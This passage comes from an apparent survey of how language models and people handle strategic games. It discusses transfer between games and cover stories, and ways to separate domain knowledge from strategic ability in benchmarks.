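But the levels may be a poor measure of ability in the guessing games. Only 14% of guesses exactly matched what a player at some level above 0 would choose. The figure was 49% in an earlier study of such games by other researchers, who gave people longer instructions and tested their understanding first. In that study, people had the same level in two games 42% of the time. Georganas and colleagues also changed the payoffs in a guessing game so that one guess was best whatever the opponent did. Behaviour hardly changed and very few people chose that guess, so many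 of them were probably not working out best responses. The researchers suggest that people have several methods for choosing a strategy, and that different games prompt different ones.

A person's level also depends on what they expect of others. *Beliefs and Endogenous Cognitive Levels* (Agranov et al., 2012) points out that someone capable of many steps of reasoning will use only a few against an opponent they think is naive. In the undercutting game, an expert who expects a random opponent should pick 4, which looks like Level-1 play. An evaluator who wants to measure the solving step should therefore tell solvers how the opponent will play.

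### Cooperation across names and games

In *The Name of the Game* (2004), Liberman, Samuels and Ross changed only the title of a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Some people played the "Community Game" and others the "Wall Street Game". People were far less likely to cooperate under the Wall Street name, according to Aaron's *Wall Street Game Teaching Note* (2024). The players were American college students and Israeli pilots. Liberman and colleagues also asked people who knew the players to predict who would cooperate. The predictions did not distinguish cooperators from defectors, and the name had a much larger effect than the predictors expected.

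The payoffs did not change, so the name probably affected how people represented the game or how they acted on their answer. It may have changed what they expected of the other player, which matters in a repeated game because cooperation now can encourage cooperation later. It may have changed how much they cared about the other player, or what they thought was appropriate. The experiment does not separate these explanations, but none of them requires a difference in people's ability to solve the game.

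Other research has found more consistency. In *Humans Display a "Cooperative Phenotype" That Is Domain General and Temporally Stable* (2014), Peysakhovich, Nowak and Rand collected decisions from more than 1,400 people. Those who cooperated in one kind of game tended to cooperate in other kinds, and tended to cooperate again when they played about four months later. Cooperation was not correlated with willingness to punish people who break norms.

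These results are compatible with a strong effect of names. Suppose one person cooperates 40% of the time in the Wall Street Game and 80% in the Community Game, while another cooperates 20% and 60%. The Community name adds 40 percentage points for both, but the first person is more cooperative under either name. Liberman and colleagues' predictors may have failed because a person's reputation among acquaintances is a worse guide to their behaviour than their own past choices.

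The consistency is also mainly evidence about propensity. Someone who often pays to help others may do so in many games without being good at working out best responses in any of them. Even this propensity doesn't always predict cooperation. *Who Cooperates in Repeated Games*, by Dreber, Fudenberg and Rand, measured altruism with a dictator game, in which one person divides money and the other has no say. People who gave more also cooperated more in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma when self-interest could not sustain cooperation, but not when it could. A model could therefore behave similarly across a benchmark's cooperation games without this being evidence that the games require the same ability.

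### What might carry over to language models

These findings are only hypotheses about language models. People tire, which may partly explain why a confusing puzzle about globes takes them so long. They also learn slowly, so Cooper and Kagel could watch strategic play spread over 36 rounds, while a model may have seen the standard analysis of a signalling game many times in training.

The biggest difference between people and models is how much text they have learned from. Gick and Holyoak's students had one useful story to remember, and most did not think of it without a hint. A model has been trained on vastly more stories, so it has more chances to find both good matches and misleading ones. Its training data very probably includes the tumour problem too. To repeat the experiment on a model, an evaluator would have to write a new problem and a new story, because a model that suggested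 aiming weak rays from several directions might be reproducing the published solution.

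## Does one pattern demand one ability? Evidence from language models

A language model can play the same game hundreds of times without remembering earlier attempts, whereas each of Gick and Holyoak's students could come to the tumour problem fresh only once. Researchers can therefore change one detail of a story and measure its effect. They can also train a model on one game and test whether it gets better at another.

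Moving the contractor problem from a hospital to a software company tests whether skill carries over between domains, because the pattern stays the same. Training a model to set bonuses and then testing it on Spence's qualifications tests whether skill carries over between patterns. Organising by pattern works best if skill carries over easily between domains and poorly between patterns. If it carried over fully between patterns, one score would be enough for all of them.

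### The same game in different settings

*Strategic Behavior of Large Language Models* (Lorè and Heydari, 2023) reports an early experiment of the first kind, on GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and LLaMa-2, which are all now outdated. The experiment combined four games (the Prisoner's Dilemma, Chicken, the Stag Hunt and Harmony) with five settings: a summit of two heads of state, a meeting of two chief executives, a conference on environmental commitments, a talk between colleagues competing for promotion, and a chat between friends. The prompts gave the payoffs. Each model played each of the 20 combinations 300 times, with at most 50 tokens per answer.

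In four of the five settings, GPT-4 mostly cooperated in Harmony and the Stag Hunt and defected in the other two games. Between friends, it always cooperated. Lorè and Heydari also scored how much each game and each setting helped predict a model's choices. For GPT-4, a game mattered about three times as much as a setting on average, while for GPT-3.5 it was the other way round. For LLaMa-2, the two mattered about equally. The scores add up to 0.88 for GPT-4 and 0.05 for GPT-3.5, where 1 would mean perfect prediction. GPT-3.5 usually defected regardless of game or setting.

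GPT-3.5's results seem to reflect a lack of capability. It often defected in Harmony, where cooperating is best whatever the other player does, and its explanations contained basic arithmetic errors. GPT-4 always cooperated in Harmony, so its behaviour when the players were friends probably has another cause. It wrote about preserving the friendship in the long run, though the game's description gave it no reason to. The setting had changed either how it represented the game or what it valued. GPT-4 also tended to describe other games as versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma, which may be why it treated Chicken like one.

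In *Framing the Game*, Robinson and Burden (2025) left out the numbers and used far more stories. They asked Llama 3.3 70B to write 100 stories for each of 60 combinations of topic, relationship between the players, and real or imaginary world. Every story was supposed to be a Prisoner's Dilemma played once. Llama, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o then chose for one of the characters. The table shows how often the models cooperated in some of the groups of stories.

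| Stories | Llama 3.3 70B | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Global politics, 21st century** | 75% | 74% | 70% |
| **US business** | 30% | 38% | 43% |
| **Sporting events** | 26% | 44% | 50% |
| **All topics, players are allies** | 54% | 65% | 72% |
| **All topics, players are neutral** | 49% | 53% | 61% |

Averages hid some of the largest effects. GPT-4o cooperated 59% of the time on average in both real and imaginary worlds, but in stories about allies in fifth-century politics, it cooperated 98% of the time in the real world and 37% in an imaginary one. Some of the variation was noise from the format. When Robinson and Burden swapped which option was labelled A, GPT-4o changed its decision in 21% of stories and the other two models in 15%.

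The differences seem to arise because the stories changed the models' propensity to cooperate, not because the models failed to recognise the game. The models often named the Prisoner's Dilemma in their reasoning, and their choices varied just as much between stories when they did. But a model can name the Prisoner's Dilemma when the game is a different one, as GPT-4 often did in Lorè and Heydari's games.

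The stories may also lack the intended payoffs. In one, the heads of the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank each decide whether to attach strict or flexible conditions to loans. If both are strict, they have moderate success. If only one is flexible, it gains a short-term advantage. Nothing in the story suggests that this advantage is worth more than the moderate success. If it is worth less, the best response to a strict partner is to be strict too, and the game is not a Prisoner's Dilemma. Differences in the payoffs the stories imply could therefore explain part of the gap between topics. They are unlikely to explain the whole effect of stories, since models also cooperated far more with a story than without one in *GT-HarmBench*, where a program had checked the order of the payoffs.

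### Reasoning, beliefs and choices

Choices alone cannot show whether a story changed a model's reasoning or its preferences. Jia and colleagues tried to estimate reasoning separately, using 22 models and 13 games. They used the same levels that Georganas and colleagues applied to people, with two additions. The share of players at level k is τᵏe^(−τ)/k!, so τ is the average level. A player at level k chooses each action with a probability proportional to exp(γkU), where U is the action's expected payoff and γ measures how strongly players respond to payoffs in that game. Jia and colleagues call γ the effect of "context", by which they mean the game's complexity, not its cover story.

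In a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a Level-1 player assumes its opponent chooses at random, so it expects 1.5 from cooperating and 3 from defecting. It defects 82% of the time if γ is 1 and 95% if γ is 2. Two models can therefore behave differently even if they reason to the same depth.

The estimated levels varied widely between games. OpenAI's o1 had an average level of 4.7 in the basic competitive game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, but only 0.1 in the basic mixed-motive game, a type that includes the Prisoner's Dilemma. For DeepSeek-R1, the figures were 0.1 and 2.7. Asking Claude 3 Opus to reason step by step raised its level from 1.1 to 4.3 in the competitive game and lowered it from 3.4 to 0.3 in a cooperation game. If all these scores measured one ability, the same prompt should not have raised one and lowered another.

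However, these estimates are an unreliable measure of ability. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, every player above Level 0 defects more often than not. If a model always cooperates because it values the other player's payoff, the closest fit is a player that chooses at random, so a propensity to cooperate looks like a lack of reasoning. A single defection rate also cannot determine both a model's average level and its sensitivity to payoffs. A model that defects 75% of the time could have an average level of 0.7 and respond very sharply to payoffs, or an average level of 2 and respond weakly. With only 30 runs of each game, chance adds further error.

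Some prompts changed the model's persona but kept the payoffs the same. GPT-4o's estimated level was higher when the prompt described it as a woman than as a man. Changing the persona is effectively changing the cover story, though here too it is hard to tell reasoning from preference.

Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, examined both the internal activity and the choices of Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B. In one of their games, a model repeatedly plays an opponent who chooses between actions A and B with fixed probabilities. The researchers trained a probe, a simple statistical tool, to estimate those probabilities from the model's internal activity. They compared the probe's estimate with the one the model gave when asked, and with the model's choices in the game.

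Suppose action A scores 2 if the opponent plays A and 8 if the opponent plays B, while action B scores 6 and 4 in the same cases. Against an opponent who plays A 70% of the time, A averages 3.8 and B averages 5.4. A model that plays A may have predicted the opponent's behaviour incorrectly, or it may have predicted it correctly and failed to use the prediction.

Sobotka and colleagues found both problems. The probe's estimates were usually more accurate than the models' own statements, and a player who acted on them would have earned more than the models in about 95% of games. That figure includes games where the model gave the worse action only a small probability, so the size of the loss is a better measure. Llama achieved 34% of the possible improvement over random play, and acting on the probe's estimate would have achieved 96% of the remaining improvement.

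One cause was a preference for the letter A, which persisted when the researchers listed B first. Another may have been a failure to compare payoffs. The researchers drew the payoffs at random, so in about half of the games one action is better whatever the opponent does, and a player can find it without any belief about the opponent.

The researchers then put some of the experiments into realistic stories. In one, the model played a chief executive choosing a business strategy before each meeting with another firm. A word game about finding the player who does not know a secret word became a story about four analysts, one of them a spy. The main findings about beliefs held. Except on the secret word, the probes were still more accurate than the models' statements. Accuracy still fell when a model had to combine several inferences, and models again updated their beliefs less well as a game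 went on. But the smaller models became much worse at estimating the opponent's strategy. Sobotka and colleagues suggest that irrelevant details in the story left these models with less capacity for the problem.

This is good evidence that some inference carries over from a bare game to a story, at least in larger models. But the chief executive's prompt lists the payoffs just as the bare game does, so the experiment doesn't test whether models can understand a story without that help. The researchers repeated only the experiments on forming and updating beliefs, so the results don't show whether models act on their beliefs any better or worse in a realistic setting.

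Newer models failed to act on their beliefs less often. In 8.5% of trials of bare games with two actions, GPT-5.4 mini would have earned more by acting on its stated belief. The share rose to 28.1% when the researchers added a third action. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which could reason in writing before answering, mostly lost the preference for particular letters.

### Training on one game and testing on another

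Caiata, Pulyassary and colleagues (2026), in *Strategy, Not Payoffs*, ran the largest of the experiments on transfer between games. They fine-tuned a separate copy of each of 49 small models on each of 15 games, including the Prisoner's Dilemma, Chicken and rock-paper-scissors. Each copy received 20,000 examples of equilibrium play in one game, and they then tested it on the other 14. The prompts described only the payoffs, with random letters for the actions and no game name or story.

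The researchers measured error as the average squared difference between the model's probability of choosing each action and the equilibrium probability. Their transfer score is the logarithm of the ratio of the error before training to the error after it, with a small constant added to both errors. If training on Chicken halved a model's error in the Stag Hunt, the score would be about 0.7. A score of zero means no change, and a negative score means training increased the error.

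The pair of games explained 77.1% of the variance in these scores and the model only 2.8%, so if training on one game helped one small model with another game, it usually helped the other small models too. Most of the remaining variance came from particular models responding differently to particular pairs. The variance between pairs came mostly from the specific combination of games, and less from some games being good to train on or easy to improve at, although this estimate is imprecise.

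Caiata and colleagues then tried to predict the scores from two features of each game. The first, equilibrium entropy, measures how evenly a player spreads their choices in equilibrium:

H = −(1/log n) × Σ π(a) log π(a),

where n is the number of actions and π(a) is the equilibrium probability of action a. It is 0 if the player always takes the same action and 1 if every action is equally likely.

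The second, best-response switching, measures how much the best action depends on what the opponent does. For each action a, let q(a) be the share of the opponent's actions to which a is the best response, dividing ties equally. Then

S = −(1/log n) × Σ q(a) log q(a).

This is 0 if one action is always best and 1 if the best responses are spread evenly over all the actions.

The table gives some examples. The two Stag Hunts have the payoffs used earlier and differ only in the value of a shared stag. When a game had several equilibria, the researchers used the mixed one, in which players randomise so that neither can gain by changing strategy.

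| Game | Equilibrium used | Entropy | Switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Prisoner's Dilemma** | Always defect | 0 | 0 |
| **Stag Hunt, shared stag worth 4 each** | Hunt the stag 50% of the time | 1 | 1 |
| **Stag Hunt, shared stag worth 100 each** | Hunt the stag 1% of the time | 0.08 | 1 |
| **Rock-paper-scissors** | Each action a third of the time | 1 | 1 |

The researchers averaged each feature over many versions of a game with different payoffs. To test the features, they left one game out completely and predicted how well training would transfer to and from it. The features predicted this better than a baseline that used only the games' names, while descriptions based on the raw payoffs did not. Some descriptions based on the work of Marris and colleagues could predict transfer for new pairings of familiar games, but their advantage disappeared when one of the games was new.

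The baseline was weak, because a name gives the predictor no information about a game it has never seen. The researchers also tuned one setting of their predictor using results for left-out games, which may slightly overstate its performance. Still, none of the rival descriptions beat the baseline on new games, so the behaviour a game calls for seems to matter more for transfer than the exact payoffs.

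That only partly supports organising tasks by named pattern. The Prisoner's Dilemma transferred especially well to and from two games, Deadlock and Compromise. In Deadlock, both players prefer mutual defection to mutual cooperation, so there is no dilemma. A benchmark with a category for social dilemmas would probably put Deadlock in a different category.

### What fine-tuning taught the models

The scheme failed for Harmony, whose entropy and switching are both 0, as they are for the Prisoner's Dilemma, Deadlock and Compromise. The features therefore imply that Harmony should transfer to and from those games as well as they do to one another, but Caiata and colleagues found no meaningful transfer in either direction. The table gives a player's payoffs in invented examples of the four games.

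| Game | Both cooperate | Only the other cooperates | Both defect | Only this player cooperates | Always better |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Prisoner's Dilemma** | 3 | 5 | 1 | 0 | Defect |
| **Deadlock** | 1 | 5 | 3 | 0 | Defect |
| **Compromise** | 0 | 5 | 3 | 1 | Defect |
| **Harmony** | 5 | 3 | 0 | 1 | Cooperate |

The researchers point out that their features measure how firmly the equilibrium favours one action, but not which action it favours, so a model trained always to defect and one trained always to cooperate look identical on both features.

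This explains why the prediction failed, but the models' behaviour is still puzzling. They saw only random letters and payoffs, never the words "cooperate" and "defect". In all four games, the solver has to find the action that has the higher payoff whatever the other player does. A model that had learned to do this in the Prisoner's Dilemma should also have improved at Harmony. Evidently the small models learned something narrower. This matters more for organising by structure than the successful predictions do, because a dominant strategy is about the simplest structure in game theory, and skill at finding one did not carry over.

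Some of the positive transfer may not reflect strategic skill either. In Pure Coordination, where any matching choice is equally good, the equilibrium used for training gives each action a probability of 50% whatever the payoffs are. A model can learn to reproduce this without reading the payoffs, by making both answer letters equally likely. Doing the same in other games would reduce its error wherever the equilibrium is near 50–50. It would also help in a game with one right answer if the model had previously been confident in the wrong letter. Pure Coordination was one of the three best games to train on, along with Chicken and the Entry Game, which also have mixed equilibria. The transfer scores cannot distinguish this shortcut from reasoning about an opponent.

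A lower error can mean worse results for the players. In the Stag Hunt with a shared stag worth 100, a model that matched the target would hunt the stag 1% of the time, so two such models would nearly always end up with hares worth 2 each. Always hunting the stag is also an equilibrium and gives each player 100, but it would count as a large error.

The study's scope limits what we can conclude from it about benchmarks. All 49 models had 3 billion parameters or fewer, and some, such as GPT-2, are very old. The effect of model identity might be larger if the comparison included a leading model. Because no prompt contained a story, the study tests only transfer between structures, not whether a model that learned the Prisoner's Dilemma in a story about cleaners could play it in a story about software agents.

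### Two roles in the same game

In *Investigating Knowledge Transfer Across Interactive Dialogue Games*, Momentè, Shopnil and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned copies of one small model, Qwen3.5-4B, on 15 tasks from nine games played through conversation. Where a game had two different roles, they treated each role as a separate task.

Transfer often worked in only one direction. In one task, a player describes a grid of characters step by step so that a partner can redraw it. In another, a player describes a grid so that a partner can pick it out from three. Training on the redrawing task raised the model's score on the picking task by 20 points out of 100, but training on the picking task lowered its score on the redrawing task by 13. Similarity between tasks can't predict this difference, because two tasks are equally similar in both directions.

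The two roles in a single game could also interfere with each other. In Taboo, one player gives clues to a word without using certain forbidden words, and the other guesses it. Training on either role made the model about 13 points worse at the other, even though both changed the model's parameters in similar ways. Training on grid and exploration games generally transferred best, including to some word games.

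These results are exploratory and come from one small model. Each task had only 20 test games, so a gain of 20 points could come from about four of them, and most of the games are collaborative. But the Taboo result suggests that a benchmark of strategic patterns that tests models in both roles of a pattern should report the two scores separately until someone shows that they are correlated. In a principal-agent problem, for example, one role might be a hospital setting a bonus and the other a contractor deciding how carefully to clean.

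Models' scores on two games can be correlated even when training on one game does little to improve performance on the other. In *GENSTRAT*, models that did well in betting games also tended to do well in a simulated market and a negotiation. A large model might be good at all three because its original training covered the skills they need, even if extra practice at one would not improve the others. A buyer choosing between finished models needs to know whether scores are correlated, while a developer deciding what to train a model on needs to know whether practice transfers.

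### Cooperation across games and model versions

Affonso concluded from his 38 games that models are similarly competent, based partly on coordination scores from 0.62 to 0.85 and scores for depth of strategic reasoning from 0.54 to 0.90. The second range is too wide to call the models equally skilled. Even identical scores would not show that the games require one ability, since models could reach them by different means.

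The results on propensity are more informative. GPT-5 Nano, which cooperated least in the Prisoner's Dilemma, also had the lowest score for trusting others with money, at 0.03. The leading Claude models scored highest on both measures. But the more cooperative models did not demand a smaller share when bargaining. A tendency to cooperate therefore seems to carry over to only some games, even within one model.

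The cooperation rate can also change sharply from one version to the next. Among OpenAI's smaller models, it fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano. Among Google's Flash models, it rose from 8.3% for Gemini 2.0 to 56.8% for Gemini 3. An evaluator therefore has to measure it again for each new model.

Models with similar average cooperation rates can differ in when they cooperate. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time in each of the first nine rounds and never in the tenth, when the other player could no longer retaliate. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time in the last round. Gemini's change suggests that it took the end of the game into account, so its earlier cooperation was probably strategic. Claude may have valued cooperation for its own sake or may not have applied the same reasoning. Affonso planned to repeat the games with different cover stories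 but did not do so at scale, so these patterns could differ in a story about a business or a hospital.

### Which steps carry over between domains

Solving is the ability most likely to be shared between domains, provided that the model is strong and the story states the payoffs. The larger models in Sobotka and colleagues' tests drew much the same inferences in the chief executive's story as in the bare game, and GPT-4 mostly kept to its usual choices when Lorè and Heydari moved a game from a summit to a boardroom. The failure with Harmony shows that small models can learn to solve one pattern without being able to apply what they learned to other games. Whether this is also true of larger models is an open question.

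The ability to work out a game's structure from a story carries over much less reliably. The stories in *TMGBench* lowered models' scores on games they could solve from a table. When a story gives no numbers, the solver also has to judge how good each outcome is, and that can depend on facts about the domain. For example, a model has to know something about the International Monetary Fund to judge whether a short-term gain in influence is worth more to it than moderate success.

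There is too little evidence to judge whether models recognise a pattern equally well in every domain. The models Robinson and Burden tested often named the Prisoner's Dilemma in a story, but the game is famous and every story was meant to contain it. A harder test would mix stories about hidden effort, signalling and auctions with stories that have no strategic problem, and measure whether models could tell them apart equally well in each domain.

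A model's final choice is the least stable step. It varied with the topic, the relationship between the players, the letter labelling an option and the version of the model, often when the payoffs had not changed. For questions such as "what is the smallest bonus that makes careful work worthwhile?", an evaluator can reasonably combine scores from several domains after checking that the domains give similar results. Cooperation rates should be reported separately for each domain. If a model cooperates in 70% of stories about global politics and 43% of those about US business, a single rate would not help a user in either domain.

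A training experiment could test the case for organising by pattern more directly. Researchers could fine-tune a model on hidden-effort problems in hospitals, then test it on hidden-effort problems in software and on signalling problems in hospitals. The pattern would be a better guide than the domain to what the model had learned if it improved more on the software problems, and a worse one if it improved more on the hospital signalling problems.

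## Separating domain knowledge from strategic ability

A model's benchmark scores on two strategic patterns can differ widely even when it handles both equally well. Suppose a model gets 90% of finance items right and 60% of medical ones, whatever the pattern. In the benchmark, 90% of the principal-agent items are about finance and 10% are about medicine, while 10% of the signalling items are about finance and 90% are about medicine. The model scores (0.9 × 90) + (0.1 × 60) = 87% on principal-agent problems and (0.1 × 90) + (0.9 × 60) = 63% on signalling. The whole 24-point gap comes from the mix of domains, but a reader would think the model was bad at signalling.

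The mix can even reverse a real difference. Suppose that signalling items are 5 points easier for this model in both domains.

| Items | Score in finance | Score in medicine | Share of items about finance | Reported score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Principal-agent** | 90% | 60% | 90% | 87% |
| **Signalling** | 95% | 65% | 10% | 68% |

The model now does better at signalling in each domain, but its reported score is 19 points lower. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. It is a case of confounding, in which two causes vary together and a reader cannot tell from the score which one produced it. Adding more items in the same proportions would make the same misleading figures more precise.

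An evaluator who knows each item's domain can partly correct the scores by weighting finance and medicine equally, which gives 75% for principal-agent problems and 80% for signalling. But if there are 100 principal-agent items, only ten are about medicine, so the corrected score has a standard error of about 8 points. With 50 items in each domain, the standard error would be about 4 points. If every principal-agent item were about finance and every signalling item about medicine, no reweighting could separate domain knowledge from strategic ability.

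### Memory, norms, vocabulary and length

Patterns can differ in familiarity as well as domain, because only some have famous textbook versions, which a model may have memorised. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, tested for memorisation by changing the payoffs of well-known games. In the usual ultimatum game, one player offers another a share of 100 points, and if the other refuses, neither gets anything. People tend to refuse offers below about a third. In the changed version, the second player gets 40 points for refusing, so a player who wants the most points should refuse offers below 40 and accept offers above 40.

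Of 12 small open-weight models, only Qwen3-32B set its cut-off close to the human one, and it was the only one trained to reason. It refused offers of up to 30 but accepted 33 and 37, and the refusals lost it points. In a Prisoner's Dilemma changed so that cooperating was always better, the model cooperated for nine rounds and then defected in 32% of final rounds, as if it were still playing the ordinary game. A model's ability to name a game did not predict how it played, so an evaluator cannot detect this problem just by asking the model which game it is playing. All 12 models could run on a single consumer graphics card, and the leading models may do much better.

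*Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) argues against memorisation, reporting that models in Prisoner's Dilemma tournaments adapted to their opponents, including rival models whose play they could not have seen in training. This is good evidence that they were not just repeating a memorised strategy. But a model can start from a remembered strategy and then adapt it, so the finding does not make textbook games safe test items.

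Professional norms and safety training can also lower a score. A model may work out that a clinic would profit by hiding a treatment's risks and still recommend disclosing them. If most signalling items are about medicine, such answers will look like weakness at signalling. An evaluator can look for such effects by keeping the payoffs the same and changing the wording, as *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) does with plain, moral and risk-based versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma.

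The wording of an item can reveal its pattern. When Ong swapped the payoffs and removed the name of the Prisoner's Dilemma, but left in the prisoners and the words "cooperate" and "defect", GPT-4o still recognised the game. When it reasoned step by step, it opened with "defect" in only 35% of runs, although the swap had given that label to the move it normally preferred. In some of its reasoning, it replaced part of the new payoff table with the familiar one. In other cases, a revealing word makes an item easier. If the principal-agent items mention "hidden effort" and the signalling items have no similar phrase, only the signalling items require a model to recognise the pattern for itself.

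Patterns also differ in how much calculation they need. Calculating the contractor's bonus takes one inequality, while finding the best minimum price in an auction requires an average over every combination of bids. A model that makes a mistake in 2% of steps will get 94% of three-step items right and 74% of 15-step items. A benchmark could easily misreport that 20-point difference as a weakness in mechanism design.

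### An uneven grid of domains and capabilities

In *ReLE*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to separate knowledge from reasoning by sorting Chinese-language items into a grid of domains, such as healthcare, and capabilities, such as recalling knowledge or logical reasoning. They tested 304 models. The table shows how many items they list in some of the cells.

| Domain | Recalling knowledge | Logical reasoning |
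|---|---|---|
| **Science and education** | 5,200 | 21,450 (mathematics) |
| **Healthcare** | 18,300 | 5,100 (diagnosis) |
| **Finance** | 14,200 | 8,400 (calculation) |
| **Agents and tools** | 2,100 | 15,400 (planning) |

With the grid, readers can compare reasoning items across domains, which is better than comparing whole domains. About 60% of the healthcare items test recall, while two-thirds of the science items test reasoning, so a gap between the two overall scores could come from the domain or from the mix of recall and reasoning. But the reasoning column still mixes different tasks, so if a model does better at mathematics than at diagnosis, the grid doesn't show whether the model lacks medical knowledge or is worse at the kind of reasoning diagnosis requires. The cells add up to 175,971 items, about 32,000 fewer than the paper's total.

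The same problem affects the paper's analysis of failures. Lack of knowledge was the main cause of failure in healthcare, at 41%, and logical errors were the main cause in reasoning tasks, at 37%. Healthcare would probably have more knowledge failures anyway, because most of its items test knowledge. In tool use, models specialised as agents scored 74.8, compared with 62.4 for general commercial models. The researchers attribute this mainly to the specialised models' training on the exact answer format, which has little to do with how well a model chooses tools.

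Estimates of how much domains matter vary widely. In ReLE, scores in professional domains had a correlation of only 0.26 with scores in general reasoning and language. Domains mattered much less in *Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset* (2026), which studied Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. Domain labels explained only 3.5% of the variance in the main components of models' answers, and once overall ability was removed, answers were hardly more alike within a domain than between domains. The study had too few models to rule out weak domain effects. The results may differ because the exam study used only multiple-choice questions, while ReLE's domains differ in task type as well as subject.

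### Crossing and matching

A crossed design removes the problem in the opening example if every pattern has the same share of its items in each domain. A model's weakness in medicine then lowers all its pattern scores equally. With half of each pattern's items in finance and half in medicine, the model would score 75% on principal-agent problems and 80% on signalling, which ranks the two abilities correctly.

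Some cells in a crossed benchmark are hard to fill. Auctions are common in finance but rare in medicine, so a writer may have to invent an unusual medical auction, and a model may object to selling care to the highest bidder. The benchmark also does not measure how often each pattern comes up in real work. Crossing does not make the items in different cells comparable either, as ReLE's reasoning column shows.

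Matched items separate domain knowledge from strategic ability. The writer starts with one set of payoffs and writes a story around it in each domain, keeping the length, the number of steps and the size of the numbers about the same. The contractor and the invoice agent form a matched pair, since both need a bonus of 15. The writer can also vary the numbers. For example, if effort costs 9 and raises the chance of success from 0.4 to 0.7, the required bonus is 9 ÷ 0.3 = 30. Each set of numbers should appear in every domain so that no domain has easier arithmetic.

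In a game with several rounds, the opponent is part of the test item, so every model should play against the same fixed strategies, as the models did in part of Affonso's study.

Matching works better between domains than between patterns. A writer can set the bonus problem in a hospital or a bank without changing the calculation, but turning it into a signalling problem changes the calculation. Counting the steps or giving the model a calculator reduces this difference, though the model still has to decide what to calculate, which is part of the ability being tested. The writer also has to notice when a new story changes the game, as it did when unpaid trials became refunds and the upper limit disappeared.

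### Bare games and invented worlds

Each matched item can also have a bare-game version, like the one in the earlier comparison of three formats. The bare-game version removes domain facts and most professional norms, but it cannot test whether a model recognises a pattern in a story.

A prompt can hint at the answer even when the game has no domain setting. *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026) states the equilibrium in its Prisoner's Dilemma prompt and acknowledges this as a confound. It also uses games with unfamiliar payoffs whose actions are randomly labelled Circle and Square, so a model cannot solve them by remembering a famous game or by always preferring the same label.

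Another approach keeps the story but sets it in an invented world and supplies every fact. Suppose a town on a distant moon pays a keeper to tend its glow-moss. The moss survives the month with probability 0.8 if the keeper waters it every night and 0.4 otherwise. A month of watering costs the keeper 6 shells, and the town can see whether the moss survives but not whether the keeper waters it. The smallest survival bonus that makes watering worthwhile is 15 shells. Medical or financial knowledge doesn't help here, but the model still has to recognise the game that the story describes.

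Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025) used this method on a large scale in *Generative evaluation of complex reasoning in large language models*. Their benchmark, KUMO, is a one-player guessing game. In a medical version, the player sees a list of diseases, exactly one of which is correct, and a list of tests. A "knowledge book" explains which diseases each test result rules out. The player must identify the disease with as few tests as possible. A program generates the logic, and language models write the stories. The researchers produced 5,200 tasks in 100 domains, including a fantasy world.

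In the harder tasks, with 12 possible answers and 16 actions, only the models trained to reason matched university students. These models are now old, so the method matters more than the ranking. The tasks supply the facts, so a model does not fail just because it has never learned which test detects which disease. But success also depended on each domain's logical structure, meaning which answers a given action can help tell apart. The program created a different structure for each domain, so a performance gap between medicine and music might come from the structure rather than the subject. To isolate the effect of the subject, a builder would have to keep the structure and change only the names.

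Supplied facts can also contradict what a model learned in training. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that some of their generated facts are false in the real world and could mislead models. Setting the task in an invented world avoids most of these contradictions, but the model then has to read and keep track of unfamiliar terms, and a model that reads poorly may fail for that reason alone.

### Testing knowledge separately

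An evaluator could instead test domain knowledge with separate questions. A model might have to calculate what a bond is worth at a given interest rate before it answers an item about bidding for bonds. If it gets the calculation wrong, a bad bid is weak evidence that it does not understand auctions.

The questions have to test knowledge in the form the task needs. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) asked seven models to define and then use 32 concepts from game theory, literature and psychology. The models gave correct definitions 94.2% of the time. Even when they had defined a concept correctly, they failed 40% of the time to produce an example that met given conditions, and as often to edit an example so that it did or did not fit the concept. When judging whether an example fitted, they were wrong a little over a quarter of the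 time, compared with half for guessing.

GPT-4o failed to produce a valid example for seven of the nine game theory concepts, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet failed for two. These figures are rough because each model had only one attempt per concept, and all seven models are now old. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Potemkin Understanding* reproduces one of the editing tasks, about a couple choosing how to dress for a date. If both dress up, he gets 2 and she gets −3. The model has to make the game symmetric, which it could do by giving both people the same payoff in that case. DeepSeek-V3 returned a table that still contained 2 and −3. The benchmark also marked Gemini 2.0 Flash wrong, although its answer described symmetric payoffs in words, so some of the recorded failures may be formatting problems.

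Mancoridis and colleagues argue that a person who could define these concepts would rarely make such mistakes, but they did not give people the same tasks. Whether or not they are right, a benchmark builder cannot assume that a model that can define "dominant strategy" also knows how to find one. If the model later fails to do so, the builder cannot assume that the cover story caused the failure.

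A stronger check is to add a sheet of the relevant facts to a random half of the items. Suppose a model gets 60% of medical items right without a fact sheet and 80% with one, while its finance score is 90% either way. Missing facts account for 20 points of the 30-point gap between the domains. The other 10 points might come from norms, harder stories or an incomplete fact sheet. The 20-point estimate may also be slightly too high, because the fact sheet also shows which facts matter.

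### Misleading stories and unseen domains

A model may do well on familiar stories because it recognises them and recalls the usual answer. To detect this, a writer can keep the familiar setting but change the game. For example, a hospital with a camera in every ward can pay for careful work directly, so it needs no bonus. A model that answers 15 has recognised the cleaning problem but ignored the camera.

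Tests in counterfactual worlds apply a similar idea to logic. Joishy, Balappanawar and colleagues (2025), in *Flying Pigs, FaR and Beyond*, gave 11 models arguments whose conclusions were true or false in the real world. For example, if all felines are cats and all cats are Siamese, it follows that all felines are Siamese, although this is false. The researchers told the models to use only the stated premises. On average, the models were right 72% of the time when the logically correct answer matched their knowledge and 58% when it did not.

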